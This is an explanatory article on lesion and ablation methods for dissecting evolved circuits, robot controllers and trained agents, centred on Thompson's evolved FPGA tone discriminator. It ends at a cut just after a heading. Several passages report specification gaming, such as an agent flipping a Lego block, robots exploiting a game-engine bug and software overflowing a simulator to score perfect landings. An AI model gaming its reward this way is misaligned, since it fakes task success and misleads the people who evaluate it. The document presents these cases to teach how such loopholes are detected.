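# Lesion and ablation analysis of evolved and learned solutions

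## What removing parts of a solution can show

Lesion and ablation analysis is a way to learn how a system works by removing part of it and measuring how well it still performs. Neuroscientists have long studied brains this way, and engineers adopted the approach for machines. It is most useful for systems that nobody designed in detail, such as circuits, robot controllers and programs produced by evolutionary search, and agents produced by training. The product of any such process is called a *solution*. An engineer who designs a circuit by hand knows what each component is for, but when a search produces the circuit, at first nobody knows more than its score and how its parts are connected.

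### What a score leaves open

An evolutionary search starts with a population of candidate solutions, often random ones. A program scores each candidate on the task using a rule called the fitness function, copies the best-scoring ones, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats the cycle for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from the field, gives the example of a legged robot. The fitness function might measure how far the robot walks before it falls, and the program then copies and changes the controllers that travelled farthest.

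Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train an agent by trial and error, typically uses one agent instead of a population. The algorithm adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Like evolution, it keeps changes because of the score they produce, regardless of how they produce it.

A high score can come from the method the task's author had in mind, a valid method nobody had thought of, or a loophole in the test. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures out of connected blocks in the 1990s, set their fitness to average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like crawling, but got tall, rigid creatures that moved fast for a while by falling over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was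 rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down instead. The paper compares this with a valid solution that was also unexpected, the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised expert players and proved pivotal against the champion Lee Sedol.

Watching a solution is often enough to explain how it works, without removing any parts. Krcah, building on Sims's work, evolved creatures to jump and scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some very tall creatures improved on earlier jumps almost tenfold. Watching them showed that they had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and that they kicked off and toppled head-first, which swung the foot into the air.

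Watching a solution's behaviour does not reveal a flaw when that behaviour looks right. Lehman and colleagues retell an experiment in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tried to evolve networks that learn during their lifetime which objects are food and which are poison. The experimenters randomised which objects were edible every generation, so that evolution could not build the answer in. The best networks ate the food and left the poison, but they had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Because food and poison had been presented in strict alternation, a network that alternated between eating and not eating was right every time, whatever the object was.

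*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small simulated environments in which an agent learns from its reward while a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, measures how far it behaves as the designers intended. Such a function rarely exists outside test beds, because anyone who could write it would normally have used it as the score, so people resort to taking solutions apart.

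### Inside, at the edge, outside

Suppose an evolutionary search has produced a small wheeled robot that finds its way out of a maze in 95 of 100 runs. It has a distance sensor on each side, a light sensor on top and a small neural network that turns their readings into motor commands. Removing a part and measuring performance again is called an *ablation*, and an experimenter can make one in three places.

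Inside the robot, she can disable a single neuron and send the robot back into the maze. This is a *lesion*, an ablation of an internal part of a finished solution. A common way to do it is to *clamp* the part: to fix its output at a constant value, so that it no longer responds to anything. (Which constant to use is a real question, since a neuron stuck at zero and a neuron stuck at its average can have different effects.)

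An experimenter can remove an input to a robot's network by taping over the robot's light sensor. This leaves the network intact but removes one source of information.

An experimenter can remove a feature of the environment instead of a part of the robot. If a lamp happens to hang over the exit, for example, she can switch it off and leave the robot unchanged.

Taping over a robot's light sensor is a different experiment from switching off a lamp, because the tape blocks everything the sensor detects, including shadows, while the switch removes only the lamp and leaves the sensor working. The lamp might also affect the robot by a route that nobody listed as an input, such as warming it. If switching off the lamp still changes the behavior of a robot whose light sensor is taped over, such a route exists. Internal parts can also affect one another by routes missing from the wiring diagram,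 as they did in Adrian Thompson's evolved chip.

The food-and-poison networks show how ablations in different places can be combined. Blanking the inputs that identify the object would have left the networks' scores intact, and shuffling the order of presentation would have sharply lowered them. Either result alone would be suspicious, and together they would leave little doubt that the networks relied on the order instead of identifying the objects.

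Ablation results need a baseline for comparison. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It received twelve numbers, a compressed version of two successive frames, and chose among six actions. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player. In two controls, the score fell to 175 when noise replaced the game frames and to 129 when the frames were real but the connection weights were shuffled. The network's performance therefore depended on both the information in the game frames and the arrangement of its weights. The controls also show that a lesion that lowers the score to about 150 has removed all the network's skill, even though the score is well above zero.

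### Necessary parts and sufficient sets

Let N be the set of all parts of a solution and P(A) its performance when only the parts in A work. Part i is *necessary* if P(N without i), the performance after removing only that part, is clearly below P(N). A set of parts A is *sufficient* if P(A) is close to P(N). The experimenter has to decide beforehand what "clearly" and "close" mean, because scores vary from run to run. Fakhar and Hilgetag took 512 samples for each part they removed on its own. By this test, two of their network's input neurons were necessary, and silencing most of the other neurons made hardly any difference.

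A part can be necessary for a behavior without being specific to it. The maze robot needs its battery, for example, but the battery has nothing to do with navigation. In an experiment that Fakhar and Hilgetag recount, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games would still boot. Some transistors were necessary for particular games. Jonas and Kording called their results "grossly misleading" because the results suggest that the chip has transistors for those games, when transistors carry out simple functions that aren't specific to any game.

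Showing that a set of parts is sufficient tells us more than showing that a part is necessary, because whatever does the job must be in that set. But the complete solution is always sufficient, so only small sets are informative, and there may be several of them. If a robot can find the exit with either its left or its right distance sensor, each sensor is sufficient and neither is necessary. Because of this *redundancy*, researchers remove parts in combination and use Shapley values, which average each part's contribution over combinations.

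If adding a part never lowers performance, every necessary part is in every sufficient set. Suppose A is a sufficient set that leaves out part i. The solution without i still contains all of A, so it performs at least as well as A alone. Since A alone performs about as well as the whole solution, part i is not necessary.

In many solutions, removing a part can improve performance. Fakhar and Hilgetag found two neurons whose removal raised the score. A part can also be necessary only because it compensates for harm that another part does. Suppose one neuron steers a robot to the left and a second neuron corrects the steering. The robot drives in circles if only the second neuron is removed, but drives straight if both are. The second neuron is therefore necessary, even though a set of neurons without it is sufficient. Neuroscientists call this a *paradoxical lesion effect*, in which a second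 lesion restores performance that a first lesion destroyed.

### Cutting a solution and searching again

The cuts described so far show what a finished solution uses. A *retraining ablation* removes a component or an input and then runs the whole search or training again, which gives evidence about what any solution needs. Suppose the maze robot also has a compass, and it wanders when the compass is disconnected. Running the search again for a robot without a compass may produce one that follows the walls and does just as well. If so, the first robot needed its compass, but the task does not require one.

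Lehman and colleagues' collection includes a case from NERO, a video game in which robots evolve during play and players put up walls to teach them to go around obstacles. The robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, evolution produced robots that walked around the walls, so getting past a wall did not require the bug. Finding out how the wall-climbers themselves would have performed without it would require testing those same robots. Fakhar and Hilgetag, by contrast, only removed parts of their network. They held the connection weights fixed throughout, so the network could not adapt to the damage.

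If retraining without the compass succeeds even once, the task can be done without a compass. If it fails, the task may need one, or the search may have had bad luck or too little time, and only repeated runs can make the latter unlikely. A component can also matter during the search but not afterwards. For example, early robots may need a sensor to make progress, while the final robot doesn't use it. Removing the sensor from the final robot then changes nothing, but retraining without it fails.

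Machine-learning papers use "ablation study" for both lesions and retraining without a part, often for retraining, so the reader has to check which one a paper reports. Retraining takes more computation because it requires a whole search, while a lesion requires only one round of testing.

### What a solution relies on, and whether that is acceptable

Suppose the lamp experiment shows that the robot gets lost with the lamp off. This is an empirical finding, and anyone who repeats the run should get the same result. Whether it counts against the robot depends on what the task was meant to reward and where the robot will be used. If the maze is a test for work in a warehouse without lamps, the reliance is an *artifact*, a dependence on something in the test setup that the task was not meant to reward or that will be absent in use. If the robot will work in buildings with a lit sign over every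 exit, heading for the light may be a *legitimate mechanism*, a way of succeeding that the task's designer would accept and that will still work in use, even if it looks unfamiliar.

Removing parts of a solution cannot show whether it is ingenious or merely exploits a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego block and Move 37 on one spectrum and say that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart, because the verdict depends on the purpose. An agent that finds a loophole has done what the benchmark measures, so it succeeds for somebody comparing learning algorithms but fails for somebody who wants stacked blocks.

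That may go a little too far, since part of the judgement rests on facts that can be checked, such as whether the warehouse has lamps. In other cases, only judgement remains. Lehman and colleagues report an evolved lens system that outperformed two earlier families of designs by a factor of two and met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Dissecting the design would uncover nothing, because the problem was that the specification omitted a practical limit on thickness, which any optical engineer would take for granted.

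### Where the method comes from

The oldest form of the method is the study of people with brain damage. If patients with damage to one region lose an ability, the region appears necessary for it. In a "double dissociation", damage to region i impairs behaviour X but not Y, and damage to region j impairs Y but not X. Investigators conclude from this pattern that the two regions contribute independently.

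The term *ablation* came into artificial intelligence through speech recognition. The computer scientist Raj Reddy recounts that in 1971 a group of scientists recommended a five-year programme to build a system that would accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and less than 10% semantic errors. Systems of this kind combined several sources of knowledge, and the overall error rate did not show what each one contributed. Later writers credit the term to Allen Newell, who used it in a tutorial on speech-understanding systems for a 1974 symposium, printed the following year. Ablation requires a system that degrades gracefully, meaning it still does something measurable with a component missing. If removing any component makes the system fail completely, experimenters can replace a component with a crude substitute, such as an exhaustive search in place of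 a clever control strategy.

The method later spread to neural networks and evolved controllers. The speech researchers knew what each component was for and wanted to know how much it helped, but someone who lesions an evolved network starts out knowing neither. Fakhar and Hilgetag deliberately chose such a network to test how far neuroscientists can trust inferences from brain lesions. Their search algorithm, NEAT, evolves the wiring as well as the weights, which kept their own preferences out of the design.

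### Rival explanations first

Cohen (1995), in *Experimental Methods for Artificial Intelligence*, urges experimenters to ask first which research question their results will provide evidence about. In lesion and ablation analysis, this means listing the rival explanations of a solution's score before removing anything, working out what each predicts, and then making the easiest removal for which the predictions differ.

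Lehman and colleagues also describe a case from Feldt's 1997 work, which went roughly as follows. Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and got nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He suspected a bug in the evolutionary algorithm but found none, and then found the cause in the physics simulator. The evolved software produced forces so large that they overflowed the computer's number format and came out as zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing. A simple ablation in such a case is to remove the overflow by rerunning the same software with a format that holds larger numbers. This requires no study of the software's internal logic.

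For the maze robot, three explanations and three cuts might line up like this:

| If the robot... | Lamp off | Mirror-image maze | Distance sensors taped over |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows the walls | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| heads for the light | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| replays a fixed series of turns | succeeds | fails | succeeds |

Switching off the lamp takes a second, so that test comes first. If the robot still gets out, the mirror-image maze distinguishes between the other two explanations. A robot that passes both tests is a wall-follower only by elimination. Taping over its distance sensors tests this directly, because a wall-follower should then fail. If the robot gets out in all three tests, either the list of explanations is incomplete or the robot can fall back on one method when another fails. In either case, the next step is to lesion the network, first single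 parts and then several at once.

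## A full dissection: an evolved chip that tells two tones apart

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, a paper for a 1996 conference, Adrian Thompson described using an evolutionary search to wire a corner of a real chip to tell a low tone from a high one. He then took the circuit apart to see which pieces mattered. In 1999 he and Paul Layzell published a longer analysis that explained most of the circuit but did not identify the element that measures time.

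### The chip, the task and the search

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of logic cells whose functions and connections a user sets by writing bits to memory on the chip. Thompson used a Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 by 64 cells. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours and can compute any Boolean function of two inputs, such as AND or OR. It can also act as a multiplexer, a switch in which one signal selects which of two others to pass on. While computing, a cell can also pass a neighbour's signal straight through. Thompson gave the search a corner of 10 by 10 cells and set the rest of the chip to output constant values. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so 1,800 bits specified a whole circuit. No string of bits can damage this chip, so the search could try any of them.

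The circuit received a square wave, a signal that jumps between a high and a low voltage, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. Its output had to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and at 0 volts for the other. Most digital chips have a clock, a steady pulse that keeps their parts in step, which would make the task trivial because the circuit could count ticks. Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz wave takes a millisecond, at least 200,000 times longer, so the circuit had to produce behaviour far slower than that of its cells. Thompson writes that many people thought this was impossible.

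The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string onto the chip and fed the resulting circuit ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in a random order that changed with every test. (With a fixed alternation, a circuit could have scored well by alternating its output, much as the food-and-poison networks did.) An integrator, a device that adds up voltage over time, recorded the output during each burst. If i(t) is its reading for burst t, the fitness was proportional to

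|k₁ × (sum of i(t) over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of i(t) over the 10 kHz bursts)|

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed strongly between the tones, whichever tone got the high voltage. With the constants k₁ and k₂ both set to 1, circuits that merely copied their input to their output earned a small score from slight measurement effects, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson adjusted the constants, which differ by less than 1%, until copying earned nothing. An earlier test, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, had failed. Thompson stresses the importance of a test that rewards very small improvements.

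Each new generation kept the best circuit unchanged and filled the other 49 places with offspring, mostly from the higher-ranked circuits. Mutation changed 2.7 bits per string on average. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations of 50 circuits take about two weeks to test, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

The best circuit of the first generation held its output at 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best one was roughly copying its input, and by generation 2,550 it produced waveforms that, Thompson writes, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The final circuit, the best of generation 5,000, switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

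A logic gate is a group of transistors that amplifies strongly, and it behaves like logic only if designers follow rules that leave its transistors time to settle fully on or fully off. The search followed no such rules, so nobody could safely assume that the gates in the final circuit were doing logic. Nor could anyone tell from the wiring what any cell was for, because it was full of feedback loops and had no visible modules.

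### Pruning the diagram, then clamping the cells

Thompson first traced every path in the wiring diagram that leads to the output, through both wires and function units, and deleted everything else. He treated every input of a function unit as able to influence its output, even where the unit's function should ignore that input, because nobody knew exactly how these units behave inside feedback loops. About half of the cells and wires remained. This pruning takes almost no effort, but it assumes that cells affect one another only through the wires in the diagram.

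Next came lesions on the chip itself. Thompson wanted the largest set of cells that he could clamp all at once without changing the behaviour. Testing every combination of 100 cells is out of the question, so he wrote a program that built up the set cell by cell:

1. Pick a cell at random and clamp the output of its function unit at 0 or 1, also at random.
2. Measure the circuit's fitness, using longer tests than the search had used.
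3. If fitness has dropped, release the cell. Otherwise leave the clamp in place.
4. Return to step 1 with all the accepted clamps still on.

To clamp a cell's function output, he used a one-bit memory inside the cell, which the search had left unused. The computer wrote a 0 or a 1 into the memory, protected it from change and made it the source of the output. It makes sense to try both values, because a cell can look necessary at one and dispensable at the other. If the cell feeds an AND gate, for example, clamping it at 0 makes the gate always output 0, but clamping it at 1 lets the gate's other input pass through.

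The procedure is greedy: the program keeps every clamp that looks harmless at the time and never revisits it. This handles redundancy, which single lesions cannot. If either of two cells can do a job, the program clamps whichever it picks first, and the other then becomes indispensable and is left unclamped. The cells that remain at the end are a sufficient set, but not necessarily the only one, since a different order of picks could leave the other cell of the pair. A cell in the set may also be necessary only because its substitute has already been clamped. Thompson did several runs from different random starts, which help to show how much the order matters.

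### Losses too small to see

The procedure's weak point is its test for whether fitness has dropped. Fitness measurements are noisy, so the program can detect only losses above some size. Suppose the smallest loss it can detect is 1%, and eight cells each contribute 0.4%. The program clamps all eight because no single step looks harmful, and the circuit ends up about 3% worse. Comparing each step with the intact circuit instead of the previous step would catch the accumulated loss early, but the program would then leave cells tested later unclamped, regardless of how much each one contributes.

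This happened to Thompson in the extreme top-left corner of the array. Clamping some of the cells there did so little damage that even the longer tests missed it, but by the time the program had clamped them all, the total effect was quite noticeable. So, guided by the automatic runs, he clamped cells by hand, watching the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes after each one to look for rare spikes.

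Watching probably worked better than scoring because the score uses an integrator that averages the voltage over half a second, and a brief spike hardly changes that average. The same spike is obvious on the screen, and an observer who waits several minutes can catch one that a test of a few seconds would miss. Someone repeating the procedure could get the same benefit by adding a second score that counts spikes.

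### The 32 cells that remained

With the largest set of clamps in place, the circuit still told the tones apart using 32 cells. Some of these cells, shaded grey in Thompson's drawing, had been excluded at the pruning stage because no path led from them to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit perform worse.

Clamping some grey cells did much more harm than clamping others. Clamping one in the top-left corner only caused unwanted pulses in the output or a short delay before the output switched when the tone changed. Clamping the function unit of the grey cell at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, even though that unit's output isn't routed anywhere. Two active signals cross that cell on their way elsewhere. Thompson suspected a very local interaction between neighbouring components, through shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not pursue the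 question further in his first paper.

A researcher could have missed these cells at either stage of the dissection. Trusting the diagram would have meant discarding them without a test, and the automatic score might not have shown the effect of clamping the top-left ones one by one. The clamping search should therefore include even the parts that the diagram rules out.

### Heat, cold and another patch of silicon

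Thompson also tested the intact circuit outside the conditions in which it had evolved, first by varying the input frequency. With the chip at about 31 °C, its temperature during the search, the output stayed at 5 volts for every frequency above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for every frequency below 1.6 kHz. In between, it flickered from one to the other. The search had scored circuits on only two frequencies, both well outside the flickering range.

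He then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. This shifted the range of frequencies at which the output flickered. At 43.0 °C, the output for the high tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C, the output for the low tone jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. During the search the temperature had varied by about 5 degrees either way, and the circuit worked perfectly over that 10-degree range. Thompson attributes the shift to the circuit having no time reference apart from the natural behaviour of its components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays change with temperature. The gradual shift fits this explanation, because if the circuit had memorised something about the two test tones, there would be no reason to expect its dividing line to move smoothly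 with temperature.

To find out whether the circuit also relied on the part of the chip where it had evolved, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously fittest circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness, and after 100 more generations the search had recovered perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, the former best circuit again got worse and another one worked perfectly.

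The 7% loss shows that the finished circuit depended to some extent on its position on the chip. Evolution needed only 100 generations, about seven hours of testing, to adapt the circuit to its new position, so the task does not require the original region of silicon. Like the result of a retraining ablation, this recovery is evidence about what the search can find. Neither result shows that the original circuit would work on another chip, and Thompson and Layzell later reported that its performance degraded on a second, nominally identical one.

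As a remedy, Thompson planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit could score well only if it worked on all of them. He did not promise success, but saw good reason to expect that such a search would find general solutions more easily than specialised ones.

### Still during the pulse, right after it

Thompson and Layzell's 1999 analysis starts from a caution about what to expect. Engineers usually explain a machine by dividing it into subsystems and naming the job of each. An evolved circuit may have no such division, and the analyst then does better to ask narrower questions. Theirs was whether the circuit would go on working correctly for much longer than anyone had tested it. They listed eight tactics for circuits of this kind:

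| Tactic | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| Probing and abnormal conditions | Reads internal voltages; changes the input, temperature or supply voltage; swaps or disables parts; injects signals |
| Mathematics | Applies circuit theory to the whole, or to whichever parts allow it |
| Simulation | Runs a software model and changes it freely |
| Synthesis | Rebuilds the circuit from other components, whose signals are easier to reach |
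| Power consumption | Tracks the power supply closely, since changing voltages draw power |
| Electromagnetic emissions | Picks up rapid electrical changes with a tuned radio receiver |
| Evolutionary history | Finds the ancestor in which the behaviour first appeared |
| Population diversity | Compares slightly different successful circuits from one population |

Probing is risky because the measurement loads the circuit and can disturb it or stop it working. A simulated or synthesized copy can be useful even if it doesn't work, because the failure indicates that the original depends on something the copy lacks.

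They began by treating the cells as if they were ordinary logic gates, then drew the logic diagram and divided it into three parts, A, B and C. In many of the gates, one input could fix the output by itself, as a 0 on one input of an AND gate does. Because of how these gates were arranged, a high input voltage broke every feedback loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, all the gates in A and B reached fixed values and stayed there until the input fell again. Part C, a loop around a multiplexer, fed the circuit's output and most naturally settled to a constant value.

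The output changed only when the input fell from high to low. A single pulse was enough to set the output high if the pulse was short or low if it was long, and the output reached the right level within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. The length of the low stretches between pulses made no difference.

The circuit's timing was very odd. A pulse of the slow wave lasts 500 microseconds and a pulse of the fast wave lasts 50. According to the logic diagram, the circuit comes to rest after 0.02 microseconds and does nothing until the pulse ends. It then almost immediately gives an output that depends on how long it had been at rest.

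Thompson and Layzell did not trust this conclusion and checked it several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes changed or destroyed the behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from each feedback loop while the circuit was still telling pulses apart, and saw no activity during a pulse. Spikes too brief to show up at a pin could still have been travelling around the loops, so they designed a "glitch-catcher", a small high-speed circuit made from two cells of the chip, which such spikes should trigger, and it detected none.

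They then tried to copy the circuit. A simulation never told the tones apart, even though they varied its delays and stray capacitances extensively, but it did settle within a few tens of nanoseconds, as the original does. A version built from separate multiplexer chips, with similar relative delays, also failed. Either copy might simply have been poor, but the two failures together make it likely that the logic and approximate delays are not enough to make the circuit work, and that the original depended on some physical property of the XC6216.

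### The ancestor and the grey cells

Thompson and Layzell then traced the evolutionary run back to the first circuit that responded to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse and afterwards oscillated steadily at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, and the mutations had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell's function ignored. Because the feedback loops were unchanged, circulating spikes became an even less likely explanation.

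Thompson and Layzell found similar oscillations in part A of the final circuit, which can oscillate in two ways. When a pulse ends and the loops become active again, the pulse's length determines which way part A oscillates. Parts B and C use the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds to set a steady output, and C then holds that output while the rest of the circuit goes on oscillating. They could model this stage in simulation.

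It also explained what the grey cells do. The result depends on the exact delays of the signals from A to B and C, and every grey cell is on or right next to the path of these signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had an effect similar to interfering with the grey cells on the chip. Clamping a grey cell therefore most likely shifts a sensitive delay slightly, which fits the occasional spikes better than the loss of an essential component would. This doesn't explain how a cell physically alters a neighbouring signal, so the kind of coupling Thompson first suspected may still be involved.

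The cause of part A's starting state is unknown. Something changes slowly while the circuit is at rest, and it is specific to this chip, since neither copy had it. Thompson and Layzell ruled out circulating activity, heating of the chip by its own current, and metastability, in which a gate hovers for a while between its two states. They guessed that some stray capacitance was slowly charging or discharging, but could not confirm it.

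### What the partial explanation was good for

A central part of the mechanism remains unexplained, but whether that makes the analysis a failure depends on the question being asked. Thompson and Layzell distinguished between two threats to long-term use. The circuit might be sensitive to drift, noise or ageing, or its own dynamics might be erratic, so that after hours of normal operation it suddenly changed its behaviour, perhaps permanently. Simple systems with feedback can do this, and a search that tests each circuit for five seconds would not detect it.

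The logic analysis addresses the second threat. Every time the input goes high, the feedback loops break and the gates return to the same fixed state. This happens a thousand times a second even with the slow tone, so hidden activity cannot build up over hours. Thompson and Layzell could therefore conclude, without knowing how the timing works, that long-term pathologies were "highly unlikely".

The reset covers only the logic state of the gates. The unidentified slow quantity must keep changing while the gates are at rest, so the argument does not strictly rule out a slow build-up in that quantity. The argument also does not cover ageing or temperature. Anyone putting the circuit in a product would need further tests for those, since the unexplained element could be the part that drifts.

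### Exaggerations in the retelling

Popular accounts have made the circuit stranger than it was. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) reports 37 working cells, five of them disconnected from the rest, and says that disabling any of those five stopped the circuit from telling the tones apart. Thompson reported 32 cells, and the text of his paper doesn't count the grey ones. The figure of 37 may come from adding five grey cells to a total that already included them. He found a severe effect for one grey cell and small effects for those in the top-left corner. *On the Origin of Circuits* also names magnetic fields as the likely cause, while Thompson offered electromagnetic coupling as one possibility among others and the 1999 analysis pointed to delays.

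Even scholarly retellings exaggerate how sensitive the circuit was to temperature. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab, but it worked perfectly across a 10-degree range and made brief errors well outside it.

The occasional spikes, short delays and a dividing line that drifts with temperature suggest a mechanism that depends on fine timing, which is also what the 1999 analysis concluded. If removing any disconnected cell had stopped the circuit from working, the natural conclusion would have been that each one supplied something indispensable through a hidden channel.

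### Later experiments on other chips

Other researchers have found the same dependence on physical conditions in circuits they evolved. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports on oscillators, which are circuits whose output switches regularly between low and high. Their frequencies varied with temperature and from one piece of silicon to another. They also met their target frequency by running at a multiple of it, because the output was sampled too rarely to distinguish the two, an effect called aliasing. Other evolved oscillators turned out to be picking up radio signals.

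Work of this kind nearly stopped after Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, because the makers of newer chips kept secret which bits control what. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, resumed it on the Lattice iCE40, a cheap FPGA whose bit format had been reverse-engineered. As a control, they first designed a simple oscillator by hand and loaded it onto four chips of the same model, where it ran at between 9.365 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. Even a hand-designed circuit therefore varies from chip to chip, and the question is how much worse an evolved one does.

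Whitley and colleagues evolved an oscillator to match a target frequency, following an earlier task of Thompson's, and it proved far more brittle than his tone discriminator. They loaded this one circuit onto three other chips. Two produced no output, and the third ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency from the evolved one. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to 0 volts, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the chip needed several minutes to warm up before it gave its usual output. The circuit was already unstable on its original chip, where its frequency wandered by up to 100 Hz. The experiment changed the chip and the temperature without lesioning the circuit, so it cannot show which cells make the circuit sensitive to those conditions.

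A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) replicated Thompson's tone discrimination experiment by mapping his XC6200 design onto an iCE40, and raised the number of reconfigurations per second more than 130-fold over previous approaches. The task can thus be solved on a chip with quite different internals, so either the iCE40 has an equivalent of the slow property Thompson's circuit relied on, or there is another way to measure time. Faster reconfiguration also speeds up a greedy clamping search, because every new clamp means loading a new configuration, although playing the tones takes as long as before.

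Unclocked circuits have since been used for more than such demonstrations. In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024), Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues evolved the Boolean functions of the nodes in a network of gates. In one version, the network's outputs perform the task directly. In another, a trained classifier reads the outputs, so the result depends on both the evolved functions and the classifier's weights. Anyone dissecting the second version would have to lesion the network and the classifier separately.

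## Removing features of the environment

Thompson learned a good deal about his circuit without removing any of it, by heating the chip and moving the circuit to another region. Both tests change many things at once, because heat alters every component and a new region replaces them all. An experimenter who already suspects that a solution depends on a particular feature of its surroundings can test this more precisely by changing only that feature.

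Take the maze robot again, and the rival explanation that it finds the exit by heading for the lamp above it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the feature that the rival explanation needs, which here is the lamp.
2. Remove or move that feature and leave everything else alone.
3. Check that the task is still solvable, for example by sending a robot that someone has programmed to follow walls through the same maze.
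4. Make a *matched change*, one that alters the scene about as much but should not matter if the rival explanation is right. Dimming the room lights while the exit lamp stays on would do.

Moving a feature is often more informative than removing it. A light-seeking robot gets lost when the lamp is turned off, but so might a robot that doesn't seek light and is merely confused by darkness. If the experimenter instead hangs the lamp over a dead end, a light-seeking robot should drive into it, which few other explanations predict.

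The matched change also provides the right baseline. Suppose the robot gets out in 95 of 100 runs normally, in 90 with the room lights dimmed (the matched change), and in 20 with the exit lamp off. The loss due to the missing lamp is P(matched change) − P(lamp off) = 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, and the remaining loss of 0.05 is due to unfamiliar lighting.

### Oscillators that picked up a computer

In 2002 Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, reported on a search for oscillators with a target frequency of 25 kHz. Engineers normally set the timing of an oscillator with a capacitor. Layzell gave the search ten transistors and no capacitors, on a board he had developed in which computer-controlled switches connect the components. The score depended on the output's amplitude a, its average frequency f, and the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings over 2 milliseconds:

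fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz, and a alone otherwise

Here k is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when f is on target. Layzell added the separate term a because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a search that rewarded only oscillation had nothing to start from. With this term, any strong output, including noise, earned points.

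Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed a weak output of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed stable enough during each 2-millisecond test. The board's metal tracks served as an aerial. They led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms, which provided the very high input impedance needed to pick up such faint signals.

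The support for this reading came from holding a hand near one of these circuits. The circuit's output voltage rose and stayed up, and it fell again if the person touched electrical ground. The circuits were therefore sensitive enough to work as receivers, but this test cannot show where the signal came from. The paper reports no test in which the computers emitted no radio signals. Switching off the computer that ran the search would have ended the test, because that computer also set the board's switches and read the output. A grounded metal box around the board would block radio signals and let the test continue, and a cardboard box of the same size would serve as the control.

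Some earlier circuits stopped working when the oscilloscope was disconnected, because they were using its 10-million-ohm input as a path to ground. Layzell confirmed this in a simulation in which the circuit worked with a resistor in the oscilloscope's place.

Removing a feature while a solution is running can disturb the solution even if it doesn't depend on that feature. Some evolved oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. When the experimenters loaded such a circuit onto the board again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, so the likely cause was a tiny disturbance in the power supply at the moment of unplugging. The circuit did fail if the computer set the switches in a different order, so it probably depended on some initial condition, such as stored charge. An experimenter can avoid mistaking the effect of unplugging for dependence on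 the feature by restarting the solution with the feature already absent.

Bird and Layzell could not explain what controlled the timing of the genuine oscillators. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by up to 30%, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected did not oscillate. They thought the switches were almost certainly involved, but they could probe only the switches' connections, not the circuitry inside.

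An evolved circuit can depend on a fault. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), researchers sometimes powered their evolving circuits through a bad wire by mistake, and repairing the wire often stopped many of the most promising ones from working.

### The moved coin

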